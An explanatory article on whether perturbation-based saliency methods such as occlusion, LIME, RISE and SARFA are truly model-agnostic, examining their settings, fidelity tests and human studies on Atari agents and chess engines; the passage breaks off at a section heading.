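# Are perturbation-based explanations model-agnostic in practice? Evidence from game agents and face-recognition networks

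## What does it mean for an explanation method to be model-agnostic?

Perturbation-based methods explain a machine-learning model's output by altering parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog. If that probability drops sharply when the dog's face is covered but stays the same when a patch of lawn is covered, the face mattered to the output and the lawn probably did not. Repeating this across the whole picture produces a saliency map, which gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map over the original.

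Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, began this line of work on neural networks by sliding a grey square across photographs and recording, at each position, the probability that a classifier gave to the correct label. They wanted to know whether the classifier had located the object or was relying on its surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most likely label if the ball was still visible. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, describe how the idea was later applied to video, text, software code and game-playing agents.

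All that a user needs for this is black-box access: being able to submit inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. Most other ways of drawing a saliency map require a look inside. Gradient methods compute how fast the model's score S would change if each pixel of the image x changed by a tiny amount, ∂S/∂x. Integrated Gradients, a refinement, starts from a baseline image x̄ that stands for the absence of information and adds up gradients along the straight path from there to the real image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

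IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Grad-CAM uses feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. Its predecessor, CAM, works only on networks that average their last feature maps immediately before the classification layer. For transformers, researchers often use attention weights instead. All of these methods need the network's weights or intermediate results, and companies that sell access to a face-recognition system over the internet normally don't provide either.

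Perturbation methods need no such access, and their authors accordingly advertise them as model-agnostic.

### Three senses of "model-agnostic"

Calling an explanation method "model-agnostic" can mean at least three things. A method is access-agnostic if it needs only black-box access to the model. It is setting-agnostic if the same settings, such as the size of the covered region or the colour that replaces it, work for every model. It is fidelity-agnostic if its explanations have equal fidelity on every model. Fidelity, which some papers call "faithfulness", is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on.

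Authors who call an explanation method model-agnostic nearly always mean that it needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and defined the term to mean that an explainer should "treat the original model as a black box". Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) wrote in *RISE* that their method, which builds a map from thousands of randomly masked copies of an image, needs no re-implementation for each architecture and works "in principle" on any of them. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) ran five perturbation-based methods on networks that play Atari video games. They called model agnosticism the major advantage of this family because the methods "only use the in- and outputs of the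 agent". *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, repeats the claim for RISE and "any vision-based model".

As a claim about access, this is true. It misleads when readers take it to include the other two claims, which the wording of papers sometimes encourages. Huber and colleagues' 2021 preprint of the Atari study said the methods apply to any agent "without adjustments", a phrase missing from the journal version. Little can be concluded from the edit alone, but both versions list the dependence on hand-picked settings among the biggest drawbacks of perturbation methods, and the team tried 4,918 combinations of settings before starting its comparison. "Without adjustments" can only have meant that nobody has to rewrite the method's code or modify the agent.

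The LIME paper makes the broadest claim about fidelity, that its algorithm can explain any classifier "in a faithful way". Ribeiro and colleagues later qualify this. LIME explains a prediction with a linear model (a weighted sum), and if the network behaves non-linearly even very close to the input, "there may not be a faithful explanation" of that kind. They also give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of important regions can explain because the tint covers the whole picture. They recommend measuring how well the weighted sum fits and showing the user the result, which in effect means checking fidelity case by case.

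Access concerns only what a method requires. It doesn't settle questions of settings or fidelity, which depend on how a particular network responds to altered inputs, many of them unlike anything in its training data. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a position paper by the inventors of LIME, uses LIME to explain how two classifiers judge the sentiment of the sentence "This is not bad." One is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other is an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence in order. LIME produced a bar chart of word weights for both. For the LSTM, it gave positive weight to "not" and to "bad", since only the two together made the prediction positive. The paper offers this as proof that completely different classifiers fit one form of explanation, which is true as far as access is concerned. But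 the bar chart matches the structure of the logistic regression almost exactly, while for the LSTM it splits a joint effect into two separate ones. A reader who knew only the chart would wrongly conclude that "bad" on its own makes the LSTM's prediction more positive.

The distinction matters when explanations are used to compare models, as the position paper recommends. It describes replacing one model with another under the same explainer as "trivial", and says a designer choosing between rival models can explain them all with the same technique. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, also lists model comparison as an advantage. But access to both models is not enough for a comparison. When two networks yield different maps, the networks may rely on different things, or the method may be less accurate on one of them, and the maps alone don't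 show which.

### Networks and their outputs

An architecture is the design of a network's layers and connections, regardless of how the network was trained. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so that early layers respond to small areas and later layers combine those responses. For example, the first of the eight layers in Zeiler and Fergus's network passes 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels over a 224-by-224 image. A recurrent network, of which the LSTM is the best-known type, processes a sequence one step at a time and stores information from earlier steps, so covering part of the current video frame does not change what it has stored from earlier frames. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as square patches of an image, and mixes information between all of them through attention, a set of weights that it computes anew for each input.

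A user also has to choose which of the model's outputs to measure. For an image classifier, this is normally the class probability, which is the probability the model assigns to one label. There are more options for game-playing agents, which are systems that choose actions based on observations. Some agents output an action probability for each available move, while others estimate future reward. A state value estimates the future reward from the current situation if the agent continues to act as it usually does. A Q-value estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state.

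Huber and colleagues point out that a Q-value mixes two things: how good the situation is, and how good the action is within it. To separate them they subtract the average over all available actions, which gives the action's advantage:

A(I, a) = q(I, a) − average of q(I, a′) over all actions a′

Suppose an agent with two moves has Q-values of 10 and 9, and covering some region of the screen lowers them to 5 and 4. A map of the Q-value marks that region as very important. A map of the advantage gives it no importance, because the better move's Q-value is 0.5 above the average both before and after the region is covered. Both maps are correct, since they measure different quantities.

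Face-recognition networks usually turn a photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face, instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A system then compares two embeddings, typically by their cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists treated as arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. A perturbation method can alter either picture or both and measure how the similarity between their embeddings changes.

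### How occlusion, LIME and RISE work

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published explanation methods differ only in three choices: how the method removes parts of the input, which output it tracks, and how it combines the measurements into a score for each part. The choices are independent, and Covert, Lundberg and Lee recombined them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

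Removal is awkward because almost no network accepts an image with a hole in it, so every method fills the hole with black, grey, blur, noise or generated content. In their lecture slides *Removal-based explanations*, Covert and Lee (2022) write the simplest version with a mask m that is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it is removed. The altered pixel is m·x + (1 − m)·μ, where x is the original pixel and μ is a constant colour. For a noise fill, a random value replaces μ. Blurring does not quite fit this scheme. Covert and colleagues argue that a blurred region still depends on what was there, and that a large smooth object such as a mountain survives blurring. The same fill may also affect two networks differently.

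Let D be the set of all parts of the input, S the subset that remains visible, and u(S) the output that the user reads when only S is visible.

Occlusion, the grey-square method, removes one part at a time and records the drop:

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without part i)

Take an image divided into four patches, to which a classifier gives a score of 0.9. Blanking each patch in turn gives these results:

| Blanked patch | Score afterwards | Importance |
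|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05 |

The negative number for patch 4 means that its content counted slightly against the label. The map took five queries, one for the intact image and one for each patch. On real photographs the square usually moves by less than its own width, so its positions overlap and the map takes more queries. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a version that moved a 64 × 64 pixel square in steps of 8 pixels. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, that makes 21 × 21 = 441 positions if the square stays inside the frame. The user has to choose the square's size, step and colour.

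The zero for patch 3 may mean that the classifier ignores the patch, or that another patch supplies the same information. For example, patches 2 and 3 might each show one of the dog's ears, and blanking both might lower the score to 0.4. Occlusion blanks only one patch at a time, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Testing every combination would solve this, but it takes 2⁴ = 16 queries for four patches and 2⁴⁹, over 500 trillion, for 49 regions. LIME and RISE avoid this by testing a random sample of combinations.

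LIME first divides the image into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels, using a standard segmentation algorithm. It then draws random combinations of superpixels to keep, greys out the rest, and submits each altered image z to the model f. Each one also gets a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance from the original image x, so that lightly altered copies count for more than heavily altered ones. Finally LIME fits a weighted sum g, with one coefficient per superpixel, that comes as close as possible to the model's outputs. In other words it minimises

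Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels stayed. The coefficients are the explanation. To keep it readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only K of them to differ from zero; they pick the K superpixels with a selection procedure called Lasso and then fit the weights by least squares.

The user must therefore choose the segmentation algorithm and its settings, the fill, the distance, the width σ, the limit K and the number of samples. The RISE paper's comparison used 1,000 samples per image. Running time also depends on the model. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a single prediction by Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes. Sampling also means a second run can give a different explanation. *Why Should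 You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook, and *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* lists sampling variability as a drawback of model-agnostic methods in general.

RISE dispenses with superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that these may not line up with the regions that matter to the network. They did not want to switch single pixels on and off either, because scattered changes of that sort can swing a network's output for no visible reason. Their procedure starts from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 1 with probability p and otherwise to 0, with p = 0.5 in their experiments. It enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, which turns hard edges into gradual dimming, and crops it at a random offset so that cell borders fall in different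 places each time. The user multiplies the image I by each mask M, reads the score, and computes for every pixel λ

S(λ) ≈ 1/(p·N) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where N is the number of masks and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is the average score over those masks that left the pixel visible.

A RISE score is a different quantity from the drop that occlusion records. In the four-patch example, a purely additive classifier that starts from 0.25 for a blank image and adds 0.6, 0.1, 0 and −0.05 for the respective visible patches would reproduce all the occlusion results above. Over all 16 combinations, LIME without its limit on coefficients would recover these four contributions exactly, while RISE would give 0.875, 0.625, 0.575 and 0.55. The order is the same, but patch 3, which contributes nothing, scores 0.575 because the other patches were visible half the time and contributed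 to the average. A RISE map is therefore useful for comparing patches, not for its absolute values. When parts interact, as the two ears do, the methods may even rank them differently.

The table compares the three methods using the terms of the removal framework. It also gives the number of altered images each method used per explanation in the RISE paper's comparison. All three methods track the model's prediction.

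| Method | Removal | Summary | Altered images | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | constant colour under a moving square | drop in score when one region goes | 441 | size of square, step, colour |
| LIME | grey over superpixels | coefficients of a fitted weighted sum | 1,000 | segmentation, colour, distance, σ, K, number of samples |
| RISE | dimming towards zero under random masks | average score while the part is visible | 4,000 or 8,000 | grid size, p, number of masks |

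RISE has two figures in the last row because Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment for each network, using 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, both convolutional image classifiers. They had promised that RISE would need no re-implementation for each architecture, but they did retune it for each one. This is a minor problem, because extra masks only reduce noise and anyone with enough computing time could run 8,000 on both networks. The fill, the size of the square, the segmentation and the grid are more serious, because changing them changes the quantity that the map estimates, and more computing doesn't remove the need to choose them.

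### Testing whether a map is right

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network used, so an explanation map cannot be checked against a correct answer. Older evaluations compared maps with the boxes that people draw around objects. The pointing game counts a hit whenever the most salient point falls inside the right box. Petsiuk and colleagues report such scores but rightly distrust them, because a network may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and a map that correctly highlighted the grass would lose points. They proposed two tests that do not rely on human judgement.

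The deletion test removes pixels in order of claimed importance, highest first, and tracks the class probability. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an obscured image and restores pixels in the same order. A good map makes the probability rise early, so a larger area is better. In the additive four-patch example, the score starts at 0.9 and becomes 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25 as patches 1, 2, 3 and 4 are deleted in turn, which gives an area of about 0.32. Deleting them in the reverse order gives about 0.83. For insertion from a blank image, the area is about 0.83 in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and about 0.32 in reverse.

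The deletion and insertion tests also need a fill for missing pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues use a different one for each. For deletion they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they start from a heavily blurred image, because restoring pixels onto a plain background can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval region on an empty background for a balloon. The tests therefore share a weakness with the perturbation methods they are used to evaluate, since both depend on the choice of fill. Huber and colleagues left deletion out of their Atari study because it too closely resembled the way perturbation methods make their maps.

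The scores in the RISE paper are a first warning against reading such numbers across networks.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

RISE scores best within each column, and that comparison is reasonably fair because every method used the same network and the same fill. Comparisons between columns are harder to interpret. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet50, which they find intuitive because it is the better classifier. That is true for insertion, but on deletion, where lower is better, all four methods score better on VGG16. Either the maps are more faithful on ResNet50 by the insertion test and on VGG16 by the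 deletion test, or the scores partly reflect how each network reacts to blurred and blanked images, regardless of the map. The second explanation seems likelier because Grad-CAM, which makes its maps without masking, shows the same pattern.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the network. In the pointing game, RISE ranked first on VGG16 on both datasets, scoring 87.3% on one of them against 80.0% for the best white-box method. On ResNet50 it ranked third on both, behind CAM, which cannot run on VGG16, and another white-box method that it had outperformed on VGG16. On one dataset, the gap between RISE and that other method was small enough to be noise. The pointing game measures agreement with human-drawn boxes, so these results are weak evidence about fidelity, but they do not support the idea that a method's quality carries over unchanged from one network to another.

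The parameter-randomisation test checks whether a saliency map changes when random numbers replace the network's learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues devised it after noticing that some popular maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network. In the cascading version, the tester randomises the output layer, draws a new map, then randomises the next layer down, and continues until every layer is random. In the other version, the tester randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. At every step, the tester measures how similar the new map is to the original, for instance by correlating their pixel rankings. Low similarity is better, because a map that stays the same when the learned weights are gone cannot depend on what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation, a widely used gradient method, produced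 maps that stayed much the same. The test carries over easily to other architectures, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer with the same scoring.

A perturbation method can depend only weakly on a network's output layer, even though it builds its map entirely from the network's outputs. Huber and colleagues, who as far as they knew were the first to run the sanity check on perturbation methods, found this in one popular method for game agents. They did not use the test to choose settings because, they argued, it identifies methods that do not work at all but does not measure how well the others work. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results also depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed on images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label.

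## How are perturbation methods adapted to game-playing agents?

Most game-playing agents are networks trained by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives rewards such as points in the game, and adjusts its weights to collect more of them. The network's output depends on the training algorithm. A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs a Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. An actor-critic network has an actor, which outputs a probability for each action, and a critic, which outputs a single value for the state. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained both kinds on five Atari games with the same convolutional layers, and only the output layers differed.

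Agents that control simulated bodies do not choose from a list of actions. For these agents, the robustness benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026) draws occlusion maps from the change in the mean action of the policy, the agent's rule for choosing what to do.

A user with black-box access can read any of these outputs, but still has to choose which one to read and work out whether a change of 1 in one agent's output is comparable to a change of 1 in another's.

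### Noise Sensitivity

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, wanted saliency videos of whole games and found the existing gradient maps too poor for the purpose. They built their own method, which Huber and colleagues call Noise Sensitivity, for agents trained with A3C, a popular actor-critic algorithm. The network receives one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and passes it through four convolutional layers and an LSTM. For a game with n actions, its last layer has n + 1 outputs. One is the state value. The others are logits, raw scores z that a function called softmax turns into probabilities:

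probability of action a = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_a′), summed over all actions a′

To remove information around a pixel (i, j), the method blends the frame I with a blurred copy A of the same frame:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The mask M peaks at (i, j) and falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a patch of constant colour adds its own edges and colours. A grey square, for example, might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, so the network has less certain information about where the ball is. However, a patch of plain background looks the same after blurring, so it scores about zero regardless of how the agent uses it.

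The importance of the location is half the squared change in the output, with one score for the actor and another for the critic:

S_actor = ½ × Σ (z_a − z′_a)², summed over all actions a

S_critic = ½ × (V − V′)²

Here z and V are the logits and state value for the original frame, and z′ and V′ are the logits and state value for the blurred frame. The method repeats this comparison at every fifth pixel in both directions, about 256 times per frame, and enlarges the resulting map to full size. Squaring discards the sign, so the map cannot show whether a region raised or lowered the agent's preference for an action.

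The actor's and critic's maps often look quite different. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien while the agent was taking aim, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien only when the shot was about to earn points. In Breakout, where strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, the critic's map lit up at the tunnel's location within 20 frames and stayed lit for the next 70. The team drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red on the same frame, but the brightness of the two colours cannot be compared because the code in a notebook by Greydanus (2017) scales them by different factors for display.

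The method uses logits instead of probabilities because they gave sharper maps, according to a footnote. The likely reason is that probabilities hardly change when an agent is confident. For example, if the logits of three actions go from (10, 0, 0) to (6, 0, 0), the first action's probability only falls from 0.9999 to 0.995, while the logit score is 8.

### Agents with memory

Because the network has an LSTM, its output depends on every frame since the start of the game, but Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame. With only black-box access, this is possible in principle but very slow for a recurrent agent, because the user would have to replay the game up to that point for every altered image. A single map of frame 1,000 would take about 256,000 frames of input. A user with access to the network's internals can instead save the LSTM's state once and reload it, as Greydanus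 does in the notebook when computing gradient maps for comparison.

Memory also makes a map harder to interpret, because blurring an object in one frame leaves earlier sightings of it in the agent's memory. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, the map showed little besides the agent's own paddle and did not show the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploits the game's predictability, and had overfitted to this one opponent. They may be right, but an agent that worked out the ball's path from earlier frames could produce the same map.

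They also tried to measure the role of memory directly, by shrinking the LSTM's cell state by 1% and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders, there was no clear pattern. They call this preliminary, since the policy may be most sensitive to any kind of disturbance at those moments. The test requires access to the network's internals, so it is not a black-box method.

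### Spotting an agent that cheats

Greydanus and colleagues tested the maps against a known answer by training agents to cheat. They encoded a strong agent's preferred action as "hint pixels" at the top of each frame and trained new agents to predict that action. Control agents had the same training with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the team could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but their maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

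The team then showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfitted agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| | Overfitted agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency maps | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

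The number of students who chose correctly rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% said the overfitted agent mainly used the ball to make its decisions, and afterward the same percentage named the hint pixels.

The maps probably helped, but the study design leaves some doubt about how much. Every student saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps, so part of the gain could come from a second viewing. The cheat was also unusually easy to see on a map, because the hint pixels were in a fixed place and had nothing to do with the game. Real overfitting may involve objects that a good player would also look at.

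### Object saliency

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, thought that people need explanations in terms of objects, because maps of pixels show only a vague region. Their method finds each object by template matching, which means sliding a small reference picture across the screen and looking for close matches. It then paints over the object in the background colour and computes

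w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where s is the current screen and a is the action the agent chose. This score keeps its sign. A positive w marks an object whose presence raises the expected reward, as food should in Ms. Pac-Man, and a negative w marks one that lowers it, as a ghost should.

A screen contains far fewer objects than pixels, so a map takes few queries. Preparation takes more work, because Li and colleagues made the templates by hand for each game. The formula also requires Q-values. They write that the method can be combined with "any existing deep RL model", but the A3C agents in the same paper have no Q-value to subtract. A user would have to substitute the action's logit, its probability or the state value, and each would produce a different map.

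Iyer and colleagues tested the maps on 40 participants, using clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. In the first task, participants judged whether a set of three maps belonged to the clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second task, they predicted the agent's next move. Accuracy was nearly the same for the half who saw maps (58.0%) and the half who saw ordinary screenshots (56.5%).

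Results varied widely between the ten scenes, which the averages don't show. In one scene, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left towards a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. A map should help in cases like this, because the agent's preferences differ from a person's. The map group was also significantly better in one other scene, and the screenshot group was significantly better in a third. Ten scenes are too few for these results to be more than suggestive.

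### SARFA

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Explain Your Move*, found that both earlier methods worked badly on chess. Their main example is a position where the chess engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, attacking the black rook and queen. The move works because a white knight guards that square. Removing the white queen makes all of White's moves worse by roughly the same amount, so both earlier methods mark the queen as important although it has no part in the tactic. Removing one particular black pawn leaves the bishop move as good as before but improves a different bishop move. That changes the policy, so Noise Sensitivity marks the pawn as important too.

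Their alternative is called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It first turns the Q-values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action â loses when the original state s becomes the altered state s′:

P(s, â) = exp(Q(s, â)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions a

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

This is the "specific" part. If all Q-values rise or fall by the same amount, Δp is zero. For the "relevant" part, SARFA applies a softmax to the remaining actions alone, which gives a distribution R before the change and R′ after it. It then measures how far they diverge:

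D = Σ R′(a) × ln(R′(a) / R(a)), summed over all actions except â

K = 1 / (1 + D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. K is therefore 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing, and it falls towards 0 as they are reshuffled. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The score is meaningful only if removing the feature lowers p for the chosen action, because the harmonic mean has no sensible interpretation when Δp is negative. If an agent has only two actions, the second part of the score has no effect, since the single remaining action always has a share of 1.

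In the 2021 preprint of the Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues set K equal to the divergence D, which would give higher scores to features that disturb the other actions. The journal version has K = 1 / (1 + D) and reports the same results for SARFA, so the error was probably only in the text.

The table compares the methods on an agent with three actions whose Q-values are 2, 1 and 0, so that it chooses the first.

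| Q-values after removing a feature | Noise Sensitivity | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1): all actions improve equally | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0): only the chosen action suffers | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| (2, 1, 3): only another action improves | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

The second row corresponds to the knight and the third to the pawn. Noise Sensitivity ranks the pawn far above the knight, which Puri and colleagues criticized. Object saliency gives the pawn a score of zero, so of the two earlier methods, their objection about the pawn applies only to Noise Sensitivity. SARFA's relevance part lowers the pawn's score only from 0.59 (without it, K = 1) to 0.48.

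The low score in the third row is also debatable, because without this feature the agent would have chosen the third action. The feature therefore helps explain why the agent chose its move over the third action, but not what makes the chosen move work, which is the question SARFA is designed to answer.

### The agents and the chess study

Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, set out to understand AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, according to the project's website. Most of their chess results, however, come from Stockfish 10, which was not a neural network. It scored positions with hand-written rules and searched ahead with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. (Later versions include a small network, described in cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021).) Stockfish 10 has no gradients, so it is a good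 demonstration of what black-box access makes possible.

For Go, Puri and colleagues used MiniGo, a network trained with the AlphaGo algorithm, and their appendix adds chess maps for LeelaZero, another learned agent. For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, they reused the trained A3C agents from the Noise Sensitivity paper. They write that they assume access only to Q(s, a) in all experiments, but these A3C agents output logits and a state value, so they must have used something else in place of the Q-values, presumably the logits.

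The removal step also depends on the game. In chess and Go, SARFA removes one piece at a time, except for pieces such as the king, whose removal would make the position illegal. On Atari screens, it uses the blur from Noise Sensitivity. Removing pieces can't show the importance of an empty square, which often matters in both board games. Removing a piece can also make some moves illegal, so SARFA compares only actions available both before and after the removal. The formula therefore can't score the piece that makes the move, because without that piece there is no move to evaluate.

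In the main human study, forty chess players rated between 1600 and 2000 solved fifteen puzzles, each with one correct move. They saw each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Noise Sensitivity | Object saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

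Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with the other maps. The paper's text describes object saliency as marginally better than no map, but its table shows that it was worse. The table gives no margins of error. More importantly, a map that explains the correct move is a hint about the solution. The study shows that SARFA gives better hints, but its maps could do that even if they misrepresented how Stockfish chose the move.

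In a second test, Puri and colleagues asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and compared the majority's choice with the maps. SARFA agreed with the experts best, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, where 1 means that every piece the experts marked ranks above every piece they did not. The figure did not change when the team removed a random unimportant piece from each position. This test has a similar limitation to the first, because Stockfish 10 may not weigh pieces as experts do. Huber and colleagues rightly object that it measures agreement with human reasoning.

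### The same formula on different outputs

The first row of the comparison table, in which (2, 1, 0) becomes (3, 2, 1), shows why the type of agent matters. Noise Sensitivity scores this change as ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, while SARFA scores it as 0.

If the three numbers are the logits of an A3C agent, the action probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 both before and after the change. The agent's behavior is unaffected, so Noise Sensitivity reports importance where there is none. If the numbers are the Q-values of a DQN, the agent still chooses the same action, but its estimate of future reward rises by one point for every action, and Noise Sensitivity correctly registers this. SARFA's score of 0 correctly describes the effect on action choice for both agents, but for the DQN it leaves out the change in expected reward.

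The in-game score display is a likely example of such a feature. It shows how well the game is going but gives little indication of which button to press next. Huber and colleagues report that the other methods regularly highlighted the score for their DQN agents, while none of the SARFA maps they examined did.

It is unclear how often the logits of real A3C agents shift together. Their average can vary from frame to frame, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities and nothing in the training objective fixes the average. Subtracting the average logit before comparing would remove any shared shift. On a DQN, the same subtraction would turn Q-values into advantages, so the map would no longer show changes in the value of the state.

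Researchers have applied the Noise Sensitivity formula to different quantities under the same name. The original uses logits. Puri and colleagues restate it with the policy π, and if π means probabilities, the example above scores 0. Huber and colleagues use the vector of Q-values because a DQN has no logits. Their finding that the method depends only weakly on the output layer therefore concerns a version that its inventors never tested.

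SARFA has a related problem with scale. An actor-critic agent acts according to the probabilities given by a softmax over its logits. A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a softmax over its Q-values produces probabilities that the agent never uses and that depend on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times larger, an agent with Q-values of (2, 1, 0) would instead have (20, 10, 0) and play the same way, but the score in the second row of the table would rise from 0.62 to almost 1. The scale of Q-values varies in practice. Huber and colleagues scaled rewards so that the smallest was 1, Li and colleagues normalised them by the largest reward in the game, and a single Pac-Man agent in the Atari benchmark had Q-values around 1 in some states and around 50 in others.

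In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek distinguish an agent's behaviour (which action it takes), its predictions (how much reward it expects) and its outcomes (how much reward it gets), and argue that explanations which mix these up can mislead. A map of action probabilities explains behaviour and a map of the critic's state value explains a prediction, but neither explains outcomes. A region may strongly affect the critic's estimate without affecting play, and the estimate may be wrong. To explain outcomes, their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), works out what policy the agent would follow without a given feature and measures how its reward would change. This requires much more computation than querying the agent once per altered image.

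Another option is to compute the maps from a part of the network that all the agents have in common. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) studied two actor-critic algorithms (A2C and PPO) and two value-based ones (DQN and QR-DQN), and computed their main maps from the last hidden layer. This requires access to the network's internals. It also still depends on the outputs, because the method weights each hidden unit by its relevance to the output, which is a policy in the actor-critic agents and a set of value estimates in the value-based ones.

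## Do perturbation maps show what a game agent relies on?

The most thorough test of perturbation maps on game agents is the Atari benchmark by Huber and colleagues. They compared occlusion, LIME, RISE, Noise Sensitivity and SARFA on four DQN agents, each trained on one game. They chose Breakout and Space Invaders because DQNs play them very well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite because DQNs play them badly. Each network received the last four frames in greyscale, at 84 by 84 pixels. They ran LIME with three different segmentation algorithms, and the final tests used 1,000 states from each game.

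Researchers often tune perturbation methods by adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable. Huber and colleagues objected that a map can look convincing without matching the agent's reasoning, so they chose settings by their scores on the insertion test. Testing 4,918 combinations of settings on 1,000 states would have taken too long, so they used ten varied states, apparently all from Pac-Man. For 28 versions of occlusion, the ranking on these ten states was close to the ranking on all 1,000, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.96.

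They then took the best settings that needed no more than three seconds per map, so the benchmark compares reasonably fast versions of the methods rather than the best possible ones. Occlusion with a one-pixel black square had a tuning score of 6.76 but took eleven seconds, so they used a two-pixel square, which scored 2.33, in the final comparison.

### Randomising the network

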